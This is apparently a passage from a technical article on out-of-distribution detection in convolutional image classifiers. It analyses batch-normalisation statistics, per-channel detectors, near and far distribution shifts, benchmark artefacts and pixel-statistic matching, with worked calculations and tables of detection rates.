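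Each second-layer filter sums contributions from many first-layer channels. Suppose the noise raises one channel's mean from 0.40 to 0.63, and the second-layer filter's weights for that channel sum to 2. That channel alone shifts the second-layer mean by about 0.46. Other channels may add to the shift or cancel it, so a deviation doesn't necessarily grow from layer to layer. But a per-channel detector would miss the deviation only if it cancelled in nearly all of the network's channels.

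Batch normalisation can also enlarge deviations from the stored mean, because it multiplies them by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this factor averaged about 23.3, with little variation, across the 2,048 channels of a ResNet-50's last normalisation layer. They infer that moderate shifts in individual channels add up to a large distance between the average in-distribution image and the average OOD image, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

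The factor of 23 multiplies the normal variation as well as the shift, so it does not make the shift easier to detect. Suppose a channel has a stored standard deviation of 0.05 and an OOD image shifts the channel by 0.01, which is 0.2 standard deviations. After normalisation the shift is 0.233 and the standard deviation is 1.165, so the ratio is still 0.2.

The argument about adding up channels is stronger, but it depends on how correlated the channels are. If 2,048 independent channels all shift upwards by 0.1 standard deviations, their sum moves by 4.5 of its own standard deviations, which is easy to detect. If every pair of channels has a correlation of 0.1, the same shifts move the sum by only 0.32 standard deviations. Lee and colleagues address this by assuming that the variance along the line between the two group averages stays limited.

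### Abnormally high activations at the end of the network

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) examined how a deviation appears at the final layer by recording the 2,048 activations that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 passes to it. On ImageNet images, the average activation was nearly the same in every channel. On plant photographs from iNaturalist, it varied widely between channels and was sharply higher in some. Images of pure Gaussian noise also produced overly high activations, which fits the last row of the table above.

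High activations can make the network more confident, so detectors that treat confidence as a sign of a normal image can miss out-of-distribution images. One such detector uses the energy score, which combines the network's raw scores for all classes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 44.3% of the iNaturalist images. Sun and colleagues then capped every activation at 1.0, which is above about 90% of activations on in-distribution images, and the detection rate rose to 79.6%. So the deviation that a per-channel detector measures directly can make a confidence-based detector miss the same image.

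To test whether the stored statistics were responsible, they recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics on a batch of OOD images and normalised those images with the new values. The activations became as even as those on ImageNet images. The energy score's AUROC rose from 89.95% to 99.59% against iNaturalist, from 85.89% to 99.09% and from 82.86% to 98.32% against two collections of scenes, and from 85.99% to 91.43% against Textures, a collection of surface patterns.

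The experiment is good evidence that mismatched statistics distort the last layers, but the AUROC figures are harder to interpret. The procedure needs a batch already known to be OOD, so Sun and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for their method. The in-distribution images were also still normalised with the stored statistics, so some of the separation may come from treating the two groups differently. A fairer comparison would recompute the statistics for batches of in-distribution images too.

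Stale stored statistics also can't be the only cause of uneven activations, because Sun and colleagues found similar patterns in networks with weight normalisation, which rescales the filters, and with group normalisation, which computes new statistics for every image. They call the mismatch in batch normalisation "one plausible explanation". The experiment doesn't isolate changes in pixel statistics either, because the plant photographs probably resemble ImageNet photographs in low-level statistics. The Textures dataset arguably differs more from ImageNet in this respect, and it gained the least.

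Some independent support comes from studies that aimed to improve predictions and did not propose an OOD detector. Dong and colleagues cite several, from 2020 onwards, in which updating the batch-normalisation statistics made classifiers more robust to noisy inputs. Updating them would have helped little if the old statistics had fitted the noisy images well.

### How well detectors catch far shifts

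The simplest test of the mechanism uses a score with no trained parts, the average absolute difference between channel means and stored means. Dong and colleagues found that this score separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 99.9%, using 100 randomly chosen batches of four test images, each batch entirely from one dataset. This task is easier than judging one image, because averaging four images halves the random variation in a channel's mean but leaves a shift common to all four unchanged.

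We can roughly estimate how much easier by assuming that the two groups of scores are Gaussian with equal spread. An AUROC of 99.9% then means that their averages are about 4.4 standard deviations apart. If single images had half that separation, the AUROC would be about 94%, which would still be strong for an untrained score but would leave many more errors.

For single images, Dong and colleagues used their trained classifier instead. The table shows its detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate when the only OOD examples in its training were CIFAR-10 images with shuffled blocks. The network was a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, and the energy score was used without extra training.

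| OOD images | Neural Mean Discrepancy | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.7% | 58.4% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 99.7% | 60.4% |
| Textures | 94.0% | 41.1% |

The classifier was not trained on images from any of these three collections, so it cannot have learned their particular features. In a separate test on SVHN, the first five layers were enough to reach the best AUROC, which is consistent with the deviation starting in the pixels.

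Large shifts can move the channel means even in networks without batch normalisation. Dong and colleagues trained classifiers to tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 and then tested them on SVHN. The detection rate was 96.4% with ResNet-34 and 99.9% with VGG-19, an older convolutional network that they used without batch normalisation.

MaSF, the detector that Haroush and colleagues built from p-values, doesn't use the stored mean and variance, so it tests more generally what can be detected by examining channels one at a time. The next table breaks down its average detection rate of 96.4%. TinyImageNet contains reduced-size ImageNet photographs, and LSUN contains indoor and outdoor scenes.

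| Network and training set | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | – | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 83.7% | – | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | – | 86.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | – | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 89.7% | – | 96.1% | 98.2% |
| ResNet, SVHN | – | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

On the same 18 cases, a detector that uses only the network's highest class probability caught 46.7% of the OOD images on average. It did worst on networks trained on CIFAR-100. With the ResNet, it caught 15–18%, while MaSF caught 90–98%.

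MaSF's high detection rates on TinyImageNet may partly reflect how the images were resized. Many of these photographs may resemble CIFAR's in content, since both datasets show everyday objects. But shrinking a large photograph to CIFAR's size can leave traces in its fine texture, and the worked filter shows how strongly a first-layer channel can respond to such changes.

Three of the 18 cases fall below 90%, and two of them pair CIFAR-100 with SVHN. Neural Mean Discrepancy is also weaker on this pair. Even with SVHN images among its training examples, its AUROC was 94.2% with ResNet-34 and 93.3% with a DenseNet, compared with 99.9% for both networks on crops of LSUN scenes. The two detectors have different designs but both do worse on this pair, which suggests that the cause lies in the images or the trained networks.

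Smoothness may be part of the reason. House-number crops often contain large plain areas, which lower the variance of the pre-activations much as blur does. Noise can raise the variance several times over, but smoothness can't lower it below zero, so smooth images can't deviate as far from the usual variance as noisy ones. CIFAR-100 also includes classes such as cloud, plain and sea, whose images can be smooth. If the network assigns a house number to one of these classes, its channel values may be fairly typical of that class. Comparing detection rates for smooth and detailed house numbers could test this conjecture.

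The other weak case, at 86.8%, is a DenseNet trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. The ResNet caught 98.0% on the same pair, so the network matters here. Haroush and colleagues suggest that DenseNet's design is the cause. Each of its layers passes on its input together with its new output, which makes evidence from different layers more strongly correlated. Fisher's rule then adds up similar evidence repeatedly, so its total varies more on normal images.

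### When the familiar images change as well

In all of these tests the in-distribution images were clean. In practice, fog or a faulty sensor affects images of familiar and unfamiliar objects alike, and a detector sensitive to image statistics will respond to both. Lee and colleagues tested this by applying the same corruption to the in-distribution and OOD images. They used 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at its highest severity.

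In the ImageNet tests, AUROC fell most for detectors that relied on measurements of the training images. It fell from 80.6% to 26.3% for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance (distance from the training classes, in units set by the full covariance matrix), and from 75.9% to 37.8% for a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to similar training images. The highest class probability, which needs no such measurements, fell from 86.9% to 72.8%. On CIFAR-100 the drops were smaller, from 70.0% to 59.2% for the Mahalanobis detector and from 81.2% to 65.4% for the nearest-neighbour detector.

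An AUROC of 26.3% is well below chance, meaning that corrupted images of familiar classes usually looked more anomalous than corrupted images of new classes. Neither of the two training-based detectors uses batch-normalisation statistics, so the exact figures don't carry over to detectors that do. But batch-normalisation detectors also compare new images with a fixed record of clean training data, and the first-layer calculation applies to every image with added noise, whatever its class. An alarm from a batch-normalisation detector is therefore good evidence that the images have changed, but weaker evidence that a new class has appeared.

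## Why new but similar classes are missed

A new class can also appear while the image statistics stay almost the same, and a detector may then miss it. The foxes and bicycles in CIFAR-100 are new to a network trained on CIFAR-10, but its early filters respond to them much as they do to its training images. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that two images with similar backgrounds can be close in pixel space even when the foreground objects are completely different.

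Deeper filters respond differently to different objects, and a per-channel detector can measure their output. But the detector loses much of this evidence when it pools the training classes, averages each channel over positions, and adds up thousands of channels.

### Pooling the classes

Suppose a deep channel's average over an image is about −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, the two training classes, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. With equal numbers of each, the pooled mean is 0 and the pooled variance is $1 + 0.2^2 = 1.04$. Now suppose images of foxes, an unseen class, average 0. The fox average equals the pooled mean, although it is five within-class standard deviations from both the cat and dog means.

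A score based on the pooled mean ranks the foxes as more normal than the training images. A typical cat or dog is 0.98 pooled standard deviations from the mean, while most foxes are within 0.2. If foxes also have a spread of 0.2, a random fox scores higher than a random cat or dog in about 4 in 10,000 pairs, an AUROC of 0.04%. Reversing the score would detect the foxes but miss a new class at +3.

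Suppose the class means in a channel have variance $\tau^2$, and images vary around their own class mean with variance $w^2$. A random training image then deviates from the pooled mean with variance $\tau^2 + w^2$. If a new class is similar to the old ones, its mean plausibly comes from the same spread, in which case its images also deviate with variance $\tau^2 + w^2$. Averaged over many such new classes, a score based on deviation from the pooled mean does no better than chance, however many channels it uses. A far shift is easier to detect because it can push a channel's activations outside the range of the class means.

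### Averaging over positions

Suppose a channel of 8 by 8 positions has a value of 4 at each wheel and 0 elsewhere. Any image with two wheels gives a mean of $8/64 = 0.125$ and a variance of $32/64 - 0.125^2 \approx 0.484$. An unseen vehicle with one wheel above the other therefore has the same mean and variance as a familiar one with its wheels side by side. The maximum is also 4 in both cases.

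The next layer can detect how the wheels are arranged if it has a suitable filter. For example, a 3 by 3 filter could have weights of 1 at the left and right of its middle row, zeros elsewhere, and an offset of −6. If the two wheels are in the same row, two positions apart, the filter outputs $4 + 4 - 6 = 2$ at the position between them and a negative value everywhere else. If one wheel is above the other, the output is negative everywhere. After the nonlinearity, the channel's mean is $2/64 \approx 0.03$ for the first vehicle and 0 for the second, so a later layer's statistics can reflect the difference.

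Training favours filters that help to separate the training classes. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, give the example of a dataset with only one furry animal. Fur texture is enough to recognise it, so the network may not use shape and may fail to detect that another furry animal is new.

*Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019), an earlier version of Ahmed and Courville's paper, tests whether better features help. They held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time, trained a classifier on the other nine, and used its highest class probability to detect the tenth. They measured average precision, which is the share of flagged images that are new, averaged over thresholds. A random score gets about 10%, because a tenth of the test images are new. The ordinary classifier reached 34.9%, and one that also learned to predict how an image had been rotated reached 40.2%. The rotation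 task plausibly requires features that capture how the parts of an object are arranged.

A better classifier is not always a better detector. When Ahmed and Courville masked part of each training image, classification accuracy rose slightly, from 96.03% to 96.27%, but average precision stayed about the same, at 34.4%. The benefit of rotation prediction also varies. It raised average precision only from 23.9% to 24.7% when the classes were breeds of hound. In the OpenOOD benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a detector trained on rotations beat one that used the highest class probability on near shifts from CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 92.7% against 88.0%, but did worse on near shifts from CIFAR-100, with 76.4% against 80.3%.

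### Dilution by uninformative channels

A detector that sums evidence over the whole network also sums noise. Suppose a new class shifts $k$ of the network's $n$ channels by $\delta$ standard deviations each and leaves the rest alone. Let the score be the sum of squared deviations, each measured in units of the channel's normal variation between images. If the channels are independent and Gaussian, the score has

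$$\text{normal images: mean } n,\ \text{variance } 2n; \qquad \text{new class: mean } n + k\delta^2,\ \text{variance } 2n + 4k\delta^2 .$$

Suppose images from a new class shift 50 deep channels by one standard deviation each. If the detector uses only those 50 channels, the average score rises from 50 to 100, and normal scores have a standard deviation of 10. The detector then catches about 97% of the new images at a 5% false-alarm rate. If it uses all 4,800 normalised channels of a ResNet-18, the average still rises by 50, but normal scores have a standard deviation of 98, so the detection rate falls to about 13% and the AUROC is 64%.

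Far shifts are diluted much less because they affect many channels. Under the same assumptions, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in all 4,800 channels gives a detection rate above 99%.

Haroush and colleagues describe the same problem for the two rules that MaSF uses to combine p-values. If one channel in a layer has a p-value of 0.001 and the others are unremarkable, the Simes rule gives a combined p-value of 0.064 with 64 channels but 0.51 with 512. Fisher's rule then sums a score from each layer. For 35 independent layers, the total averages 70 on normal images, with a standard deviation of 11.8. A single layer with a p-value of 0.0001 adds 18.4 instead of the average 2, which raises the total by only 1.4 standard deviations and is usually not enough to cross the 5% threshold.

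### Detection results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Haroush and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 separately, so MaSF's average detection rate of 96.4% does not include this pair. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the highest class probability had an AUROC of 86.4%, MaSF about 82%, and the Gram detector, which compares products of channels, 82.2%. At 5% false alarms, their detection rates were 33.7%, 32.4% and 38.3% respectively. Haroush and colleagues call both MaSF and Gram relatively weak on near shifts, but on this network Gram was weaker than the highest class probability only in AUROC, and it had the highest detection rate of the three.

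MaSF is much weaker when the network is trained on CIFAR-100 and the new images come from CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-34, it caught 5.7% of the CIFAR-10 images, hardly better than flagging images at random, while using the highest class probability caught 17.6%. Yet with the same network, MaSF caught 89.7% of house-number images.

If dilution is part of the problem, giving more weight to the layers that respond to whole objects should help. Haroush and colleagues tested this by changing the weight of the last layer in Fisher's sum and sharing the remaining weight equally among the other layers. The table shows detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

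| Network and test | Highest class probability | MaSF, last layer 5% | MaSF, last layer 25% | MaSF, last layer 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 40.6% | 23.7% | 40.9% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 33.7% | 34.7% | 41.8% | 39.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 18.4% | 4.8% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 17.6% | 6.1% | 4.2% | 0% |

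For networks trained on CIFAR-10, extra weight on the last layer clearly helps MaSF, which then has a higher detection rate than the highest class probability. Its AUROC is still lower, at best 85.5% with the DenseNet and 86.2% with the ResNet, compared with 89.3% and 86.4% for the highest class probability. The extra weight also lowers MaSF's average detection rate on the original 18 cases, from 96.7% with a weight of 5% to 94.2% with 25% and 58.1% with 75%.

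The zero in the last row comes from a shortage of training images. CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class, so the smallest p-value a channel can have is about 0.002. The last layer has 100 channels, so the Simes rule turns a single p-value of 0.002 into 0.2. Haroush and colleagues explain that the p-values become too coarse to separate normal images from new ones at a 5% false-alarm rate. The same detector still had an AUROC of 74.0%, which is better than chance.

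Neural Mean Discrepancy's classifier needed only the first five layers of a ResNet-34 on SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 its AUROC kept rising as Dong and colleagues added deeper layers. A logistic regression on all layers, with every channel scaled to a similar range, also relied more on deep channels for CIFAR-100. Extra early channels do little harm in this detector because the classifier can give them small weights, whereas MaSF's standard version weights every layer equally.

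Choosing better channels within a layer may be harder, because a channel that distinguishes cats from dogs may not distinguish either from a fox. In preliminary experiments, Haroush and colleagues found no substantial evidence that favouring channels that separate the training classes well works better than choosing channels at random.

### What the 95.4% result shows

Neural Mean Discrepancy reaches an AUROC of 95.4% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 when its classifier is trained on real CIFAR-100 images, so this result does not contradict the argument that per-channel statistics miss new but similar classes. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues require any OOD images used in training to come from different classes than the test images, because otherwise the task becomes ordinary supervised classification.

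The result still shows that averaging over positions leaves enough information in the channel means to separate most CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10, which limits the argument about pooling. Dong and colleagues found that the three-layer classifier was only slightly better than logistic regression, even though it can use the channel in which foxes lie between cats and dogs and logistic regression can't. OOD images must therefore lie mostly to one side of the normal ones in some weighted combination of channels.

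A detector without OOD examples needs another way to find that combination, and an unweighted average doesn't provide one. Dong and colleagues report their unweighted score only for SVHN, so its performance on CIFAR-100 is unknown, but MaSF's results and the dilution calculation suggest it would be much lower than 95.4%.

The version trained on shuffled blocks had an AUROC of 90.1% and caught 63.8% of CIFAR-100 images at a 5% false-alarm rate. The energy score had an AUROC of 87.1% and caught 43.1% at the same rate. So a weighted per-channel detector can beat a confidence-based one on a near shift without training on examples of the new classes. One possible reason is that shuffling breaks up whole objects, so the classifier learns to give weight to channels that respond to objects. Dong and colleagues report this comparison for only one network, and the detector's practical use is limited.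 If 100 of 10,000 incoming images belong to new classes, it catches about 64 of them and raises 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in nine is correct.

### Restoring the class information

Pooling has an obvious remedy, which is to compare each image with the statistics of its predicted class. With the training images, these are easy to compute. Chen, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples via Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing*, propose a way to estimate them from the network alone. For each class $c$, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels of an artificial image $\hat{x}$ to minimise

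$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\hat{x}), c\big) + \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(\hat{x}) - \bar\mu_l \rVert_2 + \sum_l \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \bar\sigma_l^2 \rVert_2 .$$

The first term is small when the network assigns the image to class $c$. The other two are small when the image's channel means and variances are close to the stored ones in every layer $l$. Chen and colleagues make 2,500 such artificial images per class and average their channel means. For a new image, the detector takes a weighted average of the channel means in each layer, measures its distance from the corresponding value for the predicted class, and adds up the distances across layers. The weights come from gradients recorded while the artificial images are generated, so the method needs no real images.

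In the example with cats at −1 and dogs at +1, the stored mean is 0, so the second term of the objective pulls every artificial cat towards 0 and away from the real cats. This doesn't seem to ruin the estimates. For the CIFAR-10 class "bird", Chen and colleagues show that the artificial images' channel means are closer to those of real birds than the stored means are. They also found that the artificial class means gave better detection than the stored means under every layer weighting they tried.

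A detector based on batch-normalisation statistics, tested on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, caught 94.5% of SVHN images (AUROC 98.8%) but only 58.9% of CIFAR-100 images (AUROC 91.1%). Using the highest class probability instead caught 41.4% of the CIFAR-100 images, so the detector did better but still missed about two in five. It also requires 25,000 artificial images for CIFAR-10, and at the same rate per class would need 250,000 for a network with a hundred classes. Averaging channels before measuring the deviation can also hide changes, because a rise in one channel can cancel a fall in another.

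MaSF already compares each image with real training images from its predicted class, but it still caught only 32.4% of CIFAR-100 images with a ResNet-34. So class information alone isn't enough to detect new classes that are similar to the training classes. They are missed partly because of dilution and partly because they resemble the predicted class.

A new class is harder to detect when it resembles the predicted class. If the earlier variance $\tau^2$ is a tenth of $w^2$, images from an unrelated new class deviate from the predicted class's mean with variance $2\tau^2 + w^2 = 1.2\,w^2$, compared with $w^2$ for normal images. Summing the squared deviations over 500 independent channels then gives an AUROC of about 98%. But a network tends to assign a fox to the known class it most resembles. If that resemblance makes the squared differences between the two class means only a quarter as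 large, the variance is $1.05\,w^2$ and the AUROC drops to about 71%.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most high detection rates in the literature come from tests that do not require recognising objects. Ahmed and Courville argue that low-level image statistics are enough to distinguish CIFAR-10 from noise, scenes or house numbers, and that even a different set of object photographs may stand out because of how its makers collected and processed the images. A detector can therefore score higher on these tests by getting better at telling datasets apart.

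*Detecting semantic anomalies* supports this with a very simple baseline. It fits a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of each colour channel in CIFAR-10 and flags images whose pixels are improbable. The baseline uses no neural network and ignores pixel positions. Its average precision was 99.0% against resized TinyImageNet photographs, 96.8% against cropped ones, 99.8% against resized LSUN scenes and 99.2% against iSUN scenes. It reached only 58.1% against cropped LSUN scenes, which often have little colour variation or texture, but a simple measure of how many edges an image contains reached about 87.5%. On held-out CIFAR-10 classes, the Gaussian baseline scored 11.2%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

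MaSF's own results show how much the preparation of images matters. Three of its test sets contain scenes, which are about equally new in content to an object classifier. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, MaSF detected 97.2% of resized LSUN images, 47.8% of cropped LSUN images and 21.7% of Places365 images. The highest class probability detected more of the Places365 images, 28.3%, even though benchmarks classify Places365 as a far test set. Cropping and resizing also change what an image shows, so not all of the difference comes from processing. But Zhang and colleagues leave the resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet out of their benchmark because obvious artefacts make them trivial to detect. Twelve of the 18 cases behind MaSF's 96.4% use one of these two datasets.

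In their benchmark, the near test sets for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and a version of TinyImageNet without the 1,203 images whose content overlaps with CIFAR. The far sets are SVHN, Textures, Places365 and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. None of the roughly 40 methods they tested scores images by comparing them with stored batch-normalisation statistics. But in their results, the gap between near and far depends on the detector. The table gives average AUROCs for detectors on a ResNet-18, including outlier exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of extra images.

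| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Energy score | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% |
| Gram detector | 58.7% | 71.7% | 51.7% | 73.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% |

For networks trained on CIFAR-100, both confidence scores do slightly better on near shifts than on far ones. The Gram detector, which measures features throughout the network, scores lower on near shifts than on far ones, by 13 points for CIFAR-10 and 22 for CIFAR-100. Its absolute scores are less certain because implementations differ. With a ResNet-34, Haroush and colleagues measured 82.2% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and Dong and colleagues measured 79.0%. The other near test set and the smaller network might explain some of the difference between these scores and 58.7%,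 but probably not all of it.

Outlier exposure has the best near-shift results in the table. Its extra images come from 597 ImageNet classes that do not appear in the test sets, so it meets the benchmark's rule against overlap. But TinyImageNet, which makes up half of the near test data, also consists of ImageNet photographs, so the method may benefit from training on images in the same style.

Ahmed and Courville recommend testing with a held-out class from the same dataset as the training classes. This removes most differences in image collection and processing, and the test can be very hard. They trained classifiers on nine kinds of car from ImageNet and used the highest class probability to detect the tenth. When the tenth was the ambulance, average precision was 11.1%, compared with 10% for a random score. Some shortcuts remain, since race cars usually appear on race tracks and ringneck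 snakes in someone's hands, so Ahmed and Courville hold out each class in turn and average the results.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing the Test* that such splits can be misleading for detectors that do not use class labels. They held out each class of CIFAR-10 in turn and ran three standard detectors on the pixels. On average, the AUROC was below 50% for 43% of the held-out classes. These classes looked more normal than the training classes, as the foxes did in the two-class example. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, this happened for only 3% of the classes.

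Ascárate and colleagues trace the difference to overlap between classes, which they measure by the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to other classes. This share was 76% for CIFAR-10 pixels and 24% for Fashion-MNIST. It would be about 90% for ten equally common classes if labels were unrelated to position in pixel space. They argue that reversing the score doesn't solve the problem, because the right direction depends on the new class, which nobody knows in advance. They think that when overlap is high, the AUROC reflects the geometry of that particular split more than the detector's general ability.

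A detector that compares channel means with pooled statistics also ignores class labels, so the warning plausibly applies to it. However, Ascárate and colleagues tested only pixels and the codes of an autoencoder trained without labels. A trained classifier's deep channels separate its training classes much better, so the classes may overlap less there. Ascárate and colleagues' measure works on any set of features, so someone planning a held-out-class test could first compute it on the channel means of labelled images.

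## Images whose pixel statistics match the training data

A held-out class shares its pixel statistics with the training images because it comes from the same collection. An image can also share them without resembling the training data, for example after someone shuffles the pixels of a photograph. A per-channel detector misses an image when the quantities that the network's filters measure match those of the training data. Matching pixel statistics alone are not enough. The table lists four degrees of matching, and the last column gives the earliest place where a difference can appear.

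| What matches | Example | Earliest measurable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance of each colour | CIFAR-100 compared with CIFAR-10 (nearly) | Variances in the first layer |
| Whole pixel histogram | A photograph with its pixels shuffled | Variances in the first layer |
| Mean and covariance of patches | A photograph with randomised phases | Means in the second layer |
| Stored statistics of every layer | An image optimised to fit them | None |

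### The mean and variance of each colour

Training code for CIFAR networks usually standardises each colour with the training set's mean and standard deviation, so these values are widely known. The table gives the commonly used ones, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The last column is the difference between the two means divided by the CIFAR-10 standard deviation.

| Colour | CIFAR-10 mean | CIFAR-10 standard deviation | CIFAR-100 mean | CIFAR-100 standard deviation | Difference in means |
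|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.4914 | 0.2470 | 0.5071 | 0.2673 | +0.064 |
| Green | 0.4822 | 0.2435 | 0.4865 | 0.2564 | +0.018 |
| Blue | 0.4465 | 0.2616 | 0.4409 | 0.2762 | −0.021 |

The standard deviations in CIFAR-100 are 5% to 8% larger than in CIFAR-10. The differences between the two datasets are small compared with the variation between photographs. If the average red value of an image has a standard deviation of 0.12, the datasets' red means are only 0.13 standard deviations apart, and a score that rises with the amount of red would have an AUROC of about 54%.

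Matching colour means also match the means of the first layer, apart from effects at the image border. A first-layer channel's mean is its offset plus, for each colour, the colour's mean times the sum of the filter's weights for that colour. The variances remain free, because they depend on how pixels vary together. For the filter (1, −1), which takes the difference between two neighbouring pixels, the output variance is

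$$\mathrm{Var}(x_1 - x_2) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the pixel variance and $\rho$ the correlation between neighbours. With $\sigma^2$ fixed, this can be anything from 0 to $4\sigma^2$.

Adjusting an image's colours does little to hide that it is out of distribution. Suppose someone rescales a smooth house-number picture until each colour channel has exactly the CIFAR-10 mean and variance. If neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.99 in that picture and 0.95 in CIFAR-10, the output of a filter that subtracts one neighbouring pixel from the other still has only a fifth of the variance it has on CIFAR-10.

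### The whole histogram, with the pixels shuffled

Shuffling a photograph's pixels leaves its histogram unchanged. If the pixels have unit variance and neighbours have a correlation of 0.95, a filter that subtracts one neighbour from the other has an output variance of $2(1-0.95) = 0.1$. After shuffling, neighbours are almost uncorrelated (their expected correlation is −1/1,023 in an image of 1,024 pixels), and the output variance rises to about 2.

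This twentyfold increase is easy to detect in the first layer. The channel's standard deviation rises from 1 to about 4.5 times the stored value. The divergence $d$ between the image's statistics and the stored ones is 8.0, ten times its value when the standard deviation doubles. If the pre-activations are Gaussian, the channel's mean after the nonlinearity rises from 0.40 to 1.78.

Shuffling lowers the output variance of filters that add neighbouring pixels. For the filter (1, 1), this variance is $2(1+\rho)$, which falls from 3.9 to 2. The variances of the sum and difference filters total 4 before and after shuffling, so shuffling moves variance from smooth patterns to differences. The relative change is far larger for the difference filter because its variance starts at only 0.1.

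Both filters respond because they span more than one pixel. A network with only one-pixel filters would process each pixel separately, so shuffling would rearrange the values in each channel without changing any channel's mean or variance in any layer. A per-channel detector built on that network could not distinguish the shuffled photograph from the original.

The shuffled images on which Dong and colleagues train their Neural Mean Discrepancy classifier change much less, because the shuffling keeps blocks of 8 by 8 pixels whole. In a row of 32 pixels, 28 of the 31 neighbouring pairs stay together. If pixels that meet at a block's edge are independent, the variance of the difference filter's output rises from 0.1 to about 0.28, less than threefold.

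The milder change may be an advantage. If every pixel moved separately, edge filters in the first layer alone could separate the two training groups, and the classifier might give little weight to the deeper channels needed to detect near shifts. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their substitutes are unrealistic and list the need for them as a limitation. They suggest estimating each channel's sensitivity from the network's weights or gradients instead.

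### Patches with the same mean and covariance

First-layer means and variances depend only on the mean and covariance of the image patches, as derived earlier. If both match the training data, the first-layer statistics will match too, however strange the image looks.

Phase randomisation produces images with matching pixel statistics. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase that fixes where its peaks lie. Edges appear where the peaks of many waves line up. Randomising the phases while keeping the strengths turns a photograph into a cloudy texture with the same power spectrum (the squared strength of each wave).

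To see why the first layer cannot register the change, let $X_{c,k}$ be the Fourier coefficient of colour $c$ at frequency $k$, and $W_{c,k}$ the corresponding coefficient of the filter. The output's coefficient $Z_k$ and its variance over $N$ positions are

$$Z_k = \sum_c W_{c,k}\,X_{c,k}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k\neq 0} |Z_k|^2 .$$

If the phase at frequency $k$ changes by the same angle $\theta_k$ in all colour channels, $Z_k$ is multiplied by $e^{i\theta_k}$, so $|Z_k|$ and therefore the variance stay the same. The mean depends only on the $k = 0$ term, which phase randomisation does not change.

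The argument assumes the same phase change in all three colours. With separate changes, the colours' contributions to $Z_k$ would add up differently, and a filter that subtracts green from red would have a different output variance. The argument also assumes circular boundaries, where a filter reaching past the right edge continues at the left. Most networks pad the border with zeros instead, which causes small differences there. The equality is also only approximate if the first layer skips positions, as in a standard ImageNet ResNet.

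An image can match the patch covariance of the training data without matching their histogram. Phase randomisation, for example, usually changes the histogram, because a sum of many waves with random phases has roughly Gaussian values. Some of these values may fall outside the permitted pixel range, and clipping them would slightly disturb the power spectrum.

Differences can appear once the first nonlinearity has acted. Consider two rows of eight pixels, each treated as a circle:

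$$A = (1, 1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1, -1), \qquad B = (0, \sqrt2, \sqrt2, 0, 0, -\sqrt2, -\sqrt2, 0).$$

Row B is row A with the phase of one wave reversed, so the two rows have the same power spectrum. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and pixels a given distance apart have the same correlation in both rows (0.5 for neighbours, for example). Every linear filter therefore has the same output mean and variance on both rows. The table shows the effect of the nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero.

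| Filter | Variance, A and B | Mean after the nonlinearity, A | Mean after the nonlinearity, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies each pixel | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Difference of neighbours | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

A second-layer filter sums such values, so its mean can differ between the rows.

In photographs this effect is likely to be much weaker than the effect of shuffling. An edge filter gives values near zero over most of a photograph and large values at a few edges. If these values follow a Laplace distribution (sharp peak, heavy tails) with a variance of 1, their mean after the nonlinearity is about 0.35. On the phase-randomised image the values are close to Gaussian, which raises the mean by 13% to 0.40, whereas shuffling more than quadruples it.

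Phase-randomised photographs differ in distribution from the originals only because photographs are not Gaussian. If both sets were Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, they would have the same distribution, and no layer could separate them. A detector is more likely to identify phase-randomised photographs using deep channels, which normally respond to edges and object parts that phase randomisation removes.

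### Shifted and rotated photographs

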